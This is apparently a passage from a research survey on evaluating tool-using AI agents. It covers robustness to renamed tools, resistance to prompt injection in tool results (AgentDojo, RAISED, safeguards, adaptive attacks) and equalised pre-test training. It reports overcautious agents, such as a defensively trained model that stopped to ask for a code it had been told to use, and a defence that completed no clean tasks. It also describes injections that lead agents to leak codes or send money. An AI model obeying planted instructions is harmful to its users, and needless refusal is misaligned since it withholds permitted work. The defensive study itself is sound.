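| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27.9 | 20.4 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 6.5 | 23.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.7 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

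The average gain is 42 points on ITC and 15 on the other benchmarks. For parameters, the gain is 46 points on ITC and 11 on the others. Training therefore improved general skill with tools, but most of the gain on ITC did not transfer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gained the most on ITC and the least elsewhere, so a large improvement on the training benchmark is a poor predictor of performance on other tools.

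More of the gain carried over between languages. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only on English tasks raised its F1 score for parameters on non-English requests by 25.3 points, compared with 34.6 points after training in all languages.

Training can also correct format errors. The small DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B produced the right format in about 19 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 79 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning might have improved watt-tool in the same way, but Zhang and Zhu did not try it. None of these tests included faulty tools, so the results only measure performance with working tools.

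### RoTBench and early training for robustness

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still use tools with damaged names. The researchers started with 105 requests and created four noisy versions of the tool lists. Slight noise adds typos to the names, and medium noise reverses them or replaces them with random strings. Heavy noise swaps names between tools or adds compulsory parameters, and the "union" version damages both tool and parameter names. The descriptions stay accurate, so a careful reader can still find the right tool. People chose the right tool for 88.6 per cent of the clean tasks and 85.7 per cent of the union tasks, while GPT-4 fell from 80.0 to 58.1 per cent.

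GPT models sometimes corrected a garbled tool name, for example by calling "predict_age", which did not exist, when the tool was named "predOict_aTge". Such corrections caused 29 per cent of GPT-4's errors in tool choice with slight noise. Ye and colleagues ran the GPT models with a ReAct prompt, and native function calling might have prevented some of these errors. A harness that matches near-identical names would also have turned many of them into successes.

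The researchers then trained a model for robustness with a method they call RoTTuning. GPT-4 wrote 4,077 new requests modelled on the original 105 and solved them through native function calling. The researchers added the same kinds of noise to some of the solutions and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 22,747 examples. They call the resulting model RoTLLaMA. These are the shares of complete calls, with the right tool, parameters and values:

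| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union | Noisy average / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 30.5 | 0.86 |
| NexusRaven-13B-v2 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 33.8 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 0.85 |
| RoTLLaMA | 42.9 | 36.2 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 0.74 |
| People | 74.3 | 74.3 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 0.96 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that RoTLLaMA is much more stable than GPT-4 because its best and worst scores are 14.8 points apart, compared with 21.0 for GPT-4. But GPT-4 scored best with medium noise, so part of its gap is an improvement over its clean score. GPT-4 is more robust by the retention ratio. Neither ranking is certain, because there were only 105 clean tasks and each clean score has a standard error of about 5 points.

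The reported gain of 16.10 points is the difference between RoTLLaMA and a version trained without the noisy examples and without LoRA, a method that fine-tunes only a small set of added weights. The gain so measured combines the effects of two changes and isn't a comparison with an untrained model. The training also included every kind of noise in the test, as well as requests modelled on the test's own. Like Lewandowska's fine-tuning of ToolLLaMA, the experiment therefore can't show whether the model would cope with a new kind of disturbance.

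Ye and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give GPT-4 the first two turns of each task, already worked. Its average score rose by 22.9 points, but the standard deviation across the five versions rose from 8.1 to 12.6, so they conclude that robustness did not improve. As a share of the average score, however, the standard deviation barely changed, from 23 to 21 per cent.

### Training for consistency across interfaces

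Tajdini and colleagues published a training method called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR) in October 2026. It is meant to address a weakness in ordinary training, which gives the same reward to a model that reads the description of a forecast tool and one that only recognises the name "forecast", because both make the same calls. The two models behave differently only when someone renames the tool.

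CIPR first replaces all tool and parameter names with neutral ones, so forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The descriptions stay the same, so the model has to read them. For each training task, CIPR then creates a second version of the tool list, in which every tool has a twin that is either described as worse, such as deprecated or slower, or has an unsuitable parameter. All tools in this version get new neutral names and a new order.

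The training compares how likely the model is to choose each tool, or to answer without a tool, in the two versions. It minimises

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × rescoring difference + λ₂ × rollout difference

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two added terms. For the rescoring difference, the method takes one response, changes only the tool names in it, and compares the model's probabilities at each decision. For the rollout difference, the model writes several responses to each version, because twins may call for different reasoning, and the method compares the average probabilities.

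Both terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of action a in the altered version, and q(a) is its probability in the version with neutral names. Suppose the model chooses the right tool with probability 0.9 and no tool with probability 0.1 in the neutral version. If new names change these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31. If the probabilities stay the same, it is zero. Training treats q as fixed, so it pulls the choices in the altered version towards those in the neutral version.

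The task loss comes from ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning method that rewards correct calls and the correct format. Tajdini and colleagues compared four versions of each base model:

- **Base:** the model without this training.
- **ToolRL:** the model after ToolRL training with the original tool names.
- **Multi-interface:** ToolRL training with neutral names and the altered tool lists.
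- **CIPR:** the same as multi-interface, plus the two consistency terms.

Qwen2.5-3B received its tools in the prompt, while Qwen3.5-4B used native function calling.

### Results with disturbances not used in training

The test contains 2,501 single-turn BFCL tasks and 13 types of disturbance in three groups. The first group adds typos to the request or adds misleading tools. The other two rename the right tool and give its familiar name to a more expensive or slower copy. Their requests either ask for the cheaper or faster option (explicit) or state no preference (implicit).

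Tajdini and colleagues had to correct BFCL's checker for this test. In tasks that originally had one tool, the checker compared each call with the first tool on the list, so it could reject a correct call after a disturbance added another tool.

| Model and tool names in the test | Clean | Typos, misleading tools | Explicit | Implicit | Average disturbed | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
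| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | | | | |
| Base, original | 63.7 | 59.9 | 24.2 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 0.53 |
| ToolRL, original | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 0.55 |
| ToolRL, neutral | 70.7 | 68.9 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 49.5 | 0.70 |
| Multi-interface, neutral | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 0.73 |
| CIPR, neutral | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 | 56.1 | 0.75 |
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | | | |
| Base, original | 84.2 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 73.9 | 0.88 |
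| ToolRL, original | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 | 76.4 | 0.90 |
| ToolRL, neutral | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 52.3 | 73.4 | 0.87 |
| Multi-interface, neutral | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 | 79.7 | 0.94 |
| CIPR, neutral | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 0.95 |

CIPR has the highest average under disturbance with both base models, and its clean scores are at least as high as ToolRL's. For Qwen3.5-4B, almost all of the difference comes from the implicit group, where the user states no preference and both tools do the same job. Calling the more expensive tool would still complete the task, but the checker counts it as wrong. Such calls made up 98.9 per cent of the cases in which ToolRL called a wrong tool. The low scores in this group therefore mainly show that the models had no tendency to choose cheap or fast tools.

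Across the 30,012 implicit tests, CIPR also made no call in 388 more tests than ToolRL did. In one test where it made no call, CIPR described both tools, recommended the cheaper one and asked whether to proceed. The checker counted this as a failure, though a user might have welcomed the question.

Some of the disturbances also resemble the training. Some of the twins are described as slower, and the training treats a call to a twin as wrong, although Tajdini and colleagues write that it never rewards a preference for a cheaper or faster tool. For Qwen2.5-3B, the consistency terms added 3.6 points in the explicit speed tests and 4.7 in the implicit ones, but only 0.7 in each of the cost tests. For Qwen3.5-4B, the implicit gain was larger for cost (2.7 points) than for speed (1.8), so similarity to the training can't explain the whole effect.

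Training on altered interfaces can also teach a model a new shortcut. In one variant for Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers replaced the twins and the reordering with a single added tool. The model then chose correctly in 70.8 per cent of the explicit tests when the right tool came first but in 16.5 per cent when the worse copy came first, apparently because it had learned to rely on position. With twins and reordering, the difference was about 14 percentage points.

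### Why each model used the tool names from its training

Tajdini and colleagues tested each model with the names it was trained on, "as it would be deployed". The same reasoning supports testing agents in their recommended setup. Unfamiliar neutral names lowered ToolRL's clean score on Qwen2.5-3B, for example, from 73.3 to 70.7.

The disadvantage is that CIPR and ToolRL then differ in setup as well as in training. CIPR needs an adapter, a program that replaces the names before the model sees them and translates its calls back. The researchers also ran ToolRL behind this adapter, which makes it possible to divide CIPR's lead into parts:

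| Change in average disturbed score | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the adapter to ToolRL | +8.9 | −3.0 |
| Training with neutral names and altered tool lists | +4.7 | +6.3 |
| Adding the consistency terms | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| CIPR's total lead over ToolRL | +15.5 | +4.3 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, more than half of the lead comes from the adapter, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The consistency terms, the new part of the method, contribute the least with both base models, except that the adapter lowers the score on Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers trained each version only once, so gains of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance in training.

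After CIPR training, robustness in these tests still depends on the adapter as well as the model. With the original names, CIPR on Qwen2.5-3B chose correctly in 28.7 per cent of the explicit tests, about the same as ToolRL's 29.6. With neutral names and the tools in the same order, CIPR scored 60.5 and ToolRL 59.7. CIPR had a clear advantage only when the worse copy came first, scoring 46.9 to ToolRL's 32.4.

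The web-shopping agent's results are stronger evidence that the model itself changed. With "find" and "press" and no adapter, it scored 5.5 before CIPR training and 76.0 after. But when the researchers swapped the names so that each suggested the other action, both versions scored zero. With the adapter, which keeps the model from seeing misleading names, the original agent scored 75.7 and the trained one 81.0.

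CIPR's advantage did not carry over fully to other benchmarks. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the Qwen3.5-4B version trained with ToolRL scored 66.7 without disturbances and 64.0 on average with them, while CIPR scored 57.3 and 56.3. CIPR had the higher retention ratio (0.98 compared with 0.96), but ToolRL completed more tasks in both conditions. The scores without disturbances have margins of error of up to 11 points.

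On RoTBench's noisy tasks, again with Qwen3.5-4B and neutral names, multi-interface training reached 49.0 per cent and CIPR reached 39.7, so the consistency terms apparently lowered the score there. With the original names, ToolRL scored 28.4, below the base model's 36.3. Tool training can thus raise a model's score on one benchmark while making it less able to handle unfamiliar names on another.

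### When a fine-tuned model is comparable with a zero-shot one

These studies suggest four conditions for comparing a specialised model with a general model that had no extra training.

Both models should attempt the same tasks, and the scoring should accept each model's own call format. Otherwise a model like watt-tool may fail for leaving out a reasoning field. If the study tests whether models follow a new format, it should report those results separately from tool choice, as Zhang and Zhu did.

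The test should use kinds of disturbance that were absent from the specialised model's training, not just new examples of the noise it was trained on. RoTLLaMA's comparison with GPT-4 does not meet this condition. CIPR's tests come closer, but its training included slower twins, so its speed tests are a weaker check than its cost tests.

A study should also report clean scores for both models, which Lewandowska did not do for her fine-tuned ToolLLaMA. It should give the disturbed scores next to the ratio, because on τ²-bench the ratio favoured the model that finished fewer tasks.

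Developers should disclose the training data, including the tools, call formats and disturbances, so that others can check for overlap with the test. BFCL's tasks are public, so either model may have trained on similar ones, and outsiders cannot check this for most general models. With disclosure, researchers can show that the specialised model had not seen the disturbance, but not that the general model had equally little practice with it. Giving every model the same training before the test is one way to reduce this uncertainty.

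Even when all four conditions hold, researchers need to test the specialised model's base model to isolate the effect of the training. On Qwen2.5-3B, for example, ToolRL training raised the average disturbed score by 6.7 points and the clean score by 9.6. Retention barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.55, so most of the improvement under disturbance came from better general performance.

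## Resistance to instructions hidden in tool results

Attackers can also plant instructions in tool results, for example in an email or web page that the agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. This is called prompt injection. An agent summarising an inbox might then send a security code to a stranger. Such attacks can work because language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AgentDojo* (2024).

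People call an agent robust to instructions hidden in tool results if its model resists them in a plain loop, if safeguards around the model stop them, or if extra training taught the model to ignore them. Only the result in a plain loop, without added safeguards or training, corresponds to inherent robustness. Safeguards reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Such rates depend on which attacks the testers used, so a rate near zero does not establish that an agent would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

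### Attack success and task success

Many later studies use AgentDojo or benchmarks modelled on it. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, including a bank and an office mailbox. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Debenedetti and colleagues combined the user tasks in each environment with the attacker goals for that environment, which gave 629 test cases. Programs rather than a judge model check the final state of the accounts and mailboxes, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

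The main security measure is

attack success rate = cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal / all attacked cases

This measure can't stand alone, because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore also report each agent's clean score on the user tasks and its score under attack:

| Model | Clean score | Score under attack | Retention ratio | Attack success rate |
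|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 0.65 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 0.73 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 0.79 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 54.1 | 0.85 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 18.3 | 0.53 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 1.02 | 8.4 |
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in 6 of 629 cases and scored almost as well under attack as without it, but it completed only a quarter of the user's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection leads them to try it. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect inability as well as resistance.

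Testers can distinguish resistance from inability by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo includes this check. If an agent completes 40 per cent of these goals when the user asks for them and 10 per cent when an attacker does, it has resisted about three quarters of the attacks it was able to carry out. Claude 3 Opus probably resisted attacks rather than failing at them, since its score without attacks was close to GPT-4o's but its attack success rate was less than a quarter as high.

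These scores come close to measuring inherent robustness in the recommended setup. Debenedetti and colleagues ran every model except Llama through its developer's own interface, following the documentation, and gave the Claude Sonnet models an extra prompt that Anthropic recommended. Llama had no built-in function calling, so they wrote the tools into its prompt. However, closed models may have built-in defences that outside testers can't see or switch off, so even tests in a plain agent loop may measure those defences as well as the model.

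### Safeguards around an unchanged model

Debenedetti and colleagues then added safeguards to GPT-4o. One is a separate classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection. Another repeats the user's request after every tool call. A third makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and blocks all other tools.

| GPT-4o with | Attack success rate | Score under attack |
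|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 47.7 | 50.1 |
| Injection detector | about 8 | 21.1 |
| Repeated request | 27.8 | 67.3 |
| Restricted tools | 7.5 | 56.3 |

The detector and the tool restriction have almost the same attack success rate, but the agent completes far fewer tasks with the detector. Restricting tools works well here because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17 per cent of cases. Every setup used GPT-4o, so the drop in attack success rate from 47.7 to 7.5 per cent is due to the harness.

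Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, had a program repeatedly rewrite the whole harness while the model stayed fixed. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which outside text may contain legitimate instructions as well as injected ones. With GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks fell from 282 to 17 out of 560, and the agent completed slightly more user tasks, with and without attacks. The program used results on AgentDyn's own cases to guide its rewrites, so the low rate may partly reflect a harness fitted to those attacks.

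The same study shows that the attack success rate can be misleading by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested CaMeL, a published defence that restricts what an agent may do with untrusted data. With CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the 60 clean tasks. With another defence, MELON, no attacks succeeded either, and the agent completed three clean tasks. Defences that block outside instructions are at a disadvantage on AgentDyn because some of its tasks require the agent to follow such instructions. These defences might also do better in a setup that their own developers had tuned.

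The defence Progent reduced the number of successful attacks from 282 to 66 with GPT-4o-mini, but raised it from 180 to 510 of 560 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The increase looks more like a fault in the setup than a measure of the defence.

### Training a model to ignore injections

In *RAISED*, published in October 2026, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues trained three open models to behave as if injected text were absent. A frozen copy of each model first invents small tasks with working tools and solves them. The researchers keep 10,000 successful solutions, and the frozen copy then writes injections for some of the tool results. The copy being trained receives each solution either with or without the injections, and training minimises

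loss = Σ D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's probability distribution for the next piece of text at position i, given the clean history, and pᵢ is the trained model's, given either the clean or the injected history. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tajdini and colleagues also used to make tool choices consistent across interfaces. The loss is zero if the trained model continues exactly as the frozen model would have without the injection.

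Many of the invented tasks require the agent to act on a legitimate instruction in a tool result. Dhouib and colleagues included these tasks because earlier training methods had made models too cautious. In one example, the original model looked up a verification code and changed a password as the user had asked. After defensive training with an earlier method, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had instructions to finish the task on its own.

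On AgentDojo, the researchers compared each trained model with its untrained base and with the base plus safeguards. "Marked results" means the harness puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to obey instructions between them. The filter is a small classifier that replaces a suspicious result with a notice. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method. "Tasks" is the task score under attack, and "attacks" is the attack success rate.

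| | Gemma-4-12B: tasks | Attacks | Nemotron-3-Nano: tasks | Attacks | Qwen3.8-27B: tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no safeguard | 64.0 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 5.8 |
| Marked results | 55.8 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 11.4 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| Filter | 42.9 | 16.1 | 35.2 | 5.7 | 58.6 | 2.7 |
| SecAlign++ | 74.8 | 1.1 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 84.2 | 1.9 |
| RAISED | 80.5 | 1.0 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 84.1 | 0.9 |

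The models in each comparison start from the same base model, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. RAISED cut Gemma's attack success rate by 38.5 points and lowered its clean score only from 84.5 to 83.5, a difference of one task in 97. The test attacks came from existing benchmarks, whereas the models wrote their own injections for training.

For Qwen, however, marking the tool results reduced attacks as much as training did, while for Gemma it made things slightly worse. A tester who added this safeguard to both untrained models would conclude that training is unnecessary for Qwen and essential for Gemma, so the benefit of training depends on how the untrained model is set up.

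The filter reduced successful attacks on all three models but also reduced the number of tasks they completed. When it detects an injection, it removes the whole tool result, including the data the user needs, so the agent has to handle a missing result instead of an attack.

Even together, the two measures don't show exactly how often an agent both completed the user's task and resisted the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects, but Dhouib and colleagues count every completed task. Untrained Gemma's two rates add up to 103.5 per cent, so in at least 3.5 per cent of cases it completed the user's task and also carried out the attack. It could have completed the task and resisted the attack in anywhere from 24.5 per cent (64.0 − 39.5) to 60.5 per cent (100 − 39.5) of cases. For RAISED, the range is 79.5 to 80.5 per cent,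 so its advantage is clear. A study could avoid this uncertainty by reporting the combined share directly.

SecAlign++ protected Gemma as well as RAISED did on AgentDojo, but it lowered Gemma's clean score from 84.5 to 77.3 on AgentDojo and from 61.7 to 45.6 on AgentDyn. Most of RAISED's advantage in clean scores seems to come from its training tasks. When Dhouib and colleagues applied the training objective of SecAlign++ to RAISED's tasks, Gemma scored 82.2 on AgentDojo and 55.6 on AgentDyn. Using RAISED's own objective increased these scores only to 83.5 and 60.0.

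More training can also lower the attack success rate while making the model much worse at other tasks. Doubling the number of SecAlign++ training steps for Nemotron cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4. AgentDojo contains no such problems, so its scores would not reflect this decline.

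### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards for two Claude models give results with and without safeguards, as VentureBeat reports:

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, within 200 attempts | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, operating a browser, per attempt | 31.5 | 0.5 |

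The figures without safeguards come closest to measuring inherent robustness. The figures with safeguards show what a customer gets from a product that includes them. A company that connects Opus 4.8 to its own browser tools can't assume it will get the 0.5 per cent figure unless it has equivalent safeguards.

The figures without safeguards still depend on the setup. Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent was measured with extended thinking on. With safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. For the Claude browser extension, Anthropic reports separate results for the model alone, the model with old safeguards and the model with improved safeguards, so readers can see how much of the progress came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

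Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the safeguards were on in this test, the result measures the model and its safeguards together, and comparing it with Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent would greatly exaggerate how much the model itself improved.

Another test, from the security firm Gray Swan, covers models from several developers. The attacker gets up to 15 attempts, and the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

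According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Cross (2026) writes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a secondary report on a news site, that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13 per cent in OpenAI's October tests. If that is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate was 2.87 per cent. A single score like this doesn't separate the model's own resistance from the effect of safeguards, so it can't be compared with either column of Anthropic's results.

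Both companies have released newer models since then. Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. The figures above do not apply to these models.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The number of attempts can change how safe an agent looks. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 per cent of the time within 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 38 per cent (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured figure is lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. By the same formula, a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt could rise to as much as 39 per cent after 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who learned from each failure might do better.

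The choice of attacks matters as much. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four fixed injection texts on GPT-4o, with success rates from 3.7 to 47.7 per cent. (One table in the paper gives 57.7 for the strongest text, apparently a misprint.) Choosing the most effective of the four for each case raised the rate to 57.6 per cent. A benchmark with only the weakest text would have made GPT-4o look highly robust.

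The ranking of two models can reverse from one attack set to another. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time against untrained Gemma and 11.7 per cent against untrained Nemotron. On the basic version of InjecAgent, an older benchmark, the rates were 1.0 per cent for Gemma and 26.7 per cent for Nemotron.

An average over a fixed list of attacks does not predict how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker can look for the cases in which an agent fails and use those repeatedly. For accidental faults, an average is a reasonable estimate of future performance if the faults tested are realistic, since a server does not time out more often because an agent handles time-outs badly.

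Defences that do well against fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, and another in which they bypassed all eight defences tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that defences tested only on static benchmarks "should not be regarded as robust". It found that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. SecAlign++, which cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma to 1.1 per cent on AgentDojo, is a shorter run of Meta SecAlign's training recipe.

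Wang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their own improved harnesses. They took cases in which a harness had completed the user's task and resisted the benchmark's attack, then searched for new attacks. Of 82 new attacks that left the user's task intact, 43 also succeeded against all four of the other harnesses they tried. Because weaknesses were often shared, an attacker would not always need access to an agent to find an attack that works on it.

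A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attacker may not have been good enough. Dhouib and colleagues tried an automated adaptive attack, but in most combinations of model and defence it never had a first success to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness. They limit their claims for RAISED to fixed attacks and leave open how well it would withstand adaptive ones.

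## Giving every model the same training before the test

A zero-shot test adds no training to any model, but the models may still be unequally prepared for it. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of failed tool calls and another on none. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) instead propose fine-tuning every model on the same data before the test. On two language benchmarks, this removed almost all of the lead that newer models had over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

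The results are good evidence that comparing models without first giving them the same training can mislead. But they come from language benchmarks without tools, and the design is hard to apply to agents.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of a test's tasks into training. For example, the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering, and the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures partly by checking benchmark results. Neither practice requires training on any actual test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable or at least unavoidable. By their definition, a developer who trains a model on simulated time-outs is training it on the task of a fault-injection test.

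Searching the training data for copied test questions does not reveal this kind of preparation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 agent training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, and checks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A model could pass this check and still have had far more practice at terminal work than its competitors.

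### How the adjustment works

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on the test task at around that time. They proceeded in four steps:

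1. They tested every model as released.
2. They fine-tuned every model on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematical examples.
3. They tested every model again.
4. For both rounds, they estimated how far apart newer and older models were at equal training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

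For the last step, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer + chance level + noise

Here "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. Below the threshold, models do no better than guessing. The researchers later repeated the comparison on other benchmarks, using the same fine-tuned models:

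| Gap between newer and older models, in points | As released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

After fine-tuning, only the gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant. The MMLU result is quite precise, but the GSM8K result is less so. In a related analysis, the remaining GSM8K gap had a standard error of 3.2 points, so the real difference could be about 6 points in either direction.

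The adjustment also changed the ranking of individual models. On MMLU, models moved 4.8 places on average and as many as 16. As released, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three families scored similarly for a given amount of compute.

Newer models can be better for users even when they only match the performance of older models trained with the same compute. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but costs much more to run.

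### Evidence that preparation caused the gap

Newer models could differ from older ones in many ways, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Extra training on the task data can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between newer and older models, and equal training can remove it.

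The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the tester measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well in that format. When the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to choose one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the newer models' advantage came from practice with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on the MMLU data reduced the gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

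Call formats may have a similar effect on agents. An agent can choose the right tool and still fail, as watt-tool did, because its training used a different format.

Models given the same data can still need different training settings. Qwen 2 and four other models became less accurate after fine-tuning with the standard learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. To check whether their settings had favoured the older models, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates. The estimated MMLU gap moved only from −0.5 to 0.5.

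### Rankings before and after equal training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether giving models the same training makes their rankings more consistent across benchmarks. They tested 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, medicine and common sense.

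For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own training data and tested it on separate questions. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a third set of questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models (61 × 24). The prompts contained no worked examples before or after training, so the trained models were still zero-shot in the prompting sense.

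They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means both benchmarks rank every pair of models in the same order, and 0 means they do so for half the pairs.

| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | As released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Models with 7 to under 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
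| Models with 9 to under 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Across all 61 models, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76 to 88 per cent after training. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of training the models raised τ only to 0.61.

Much of this agreement comes from differences in size. The 61 models include GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, and almost any sensible test will rank these two in the same order. Among models with 7 to under 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks ranked only 64 per cent of pairs in the same order, even after training. Agent studies often compare leading models of similar ability, so giving those models the same training might make their rankings only slightly more consistent.

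Agreement also doesn't prove that the trained ranking is right, since fine-tuning could introduce a shared bias. To argue against this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predict ordinary text. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (τ = 0.78), and they conclude that the trained rankings reflect "inherent model potential". The evidence is weaker for models trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51), which are the kind people normally use as agents.

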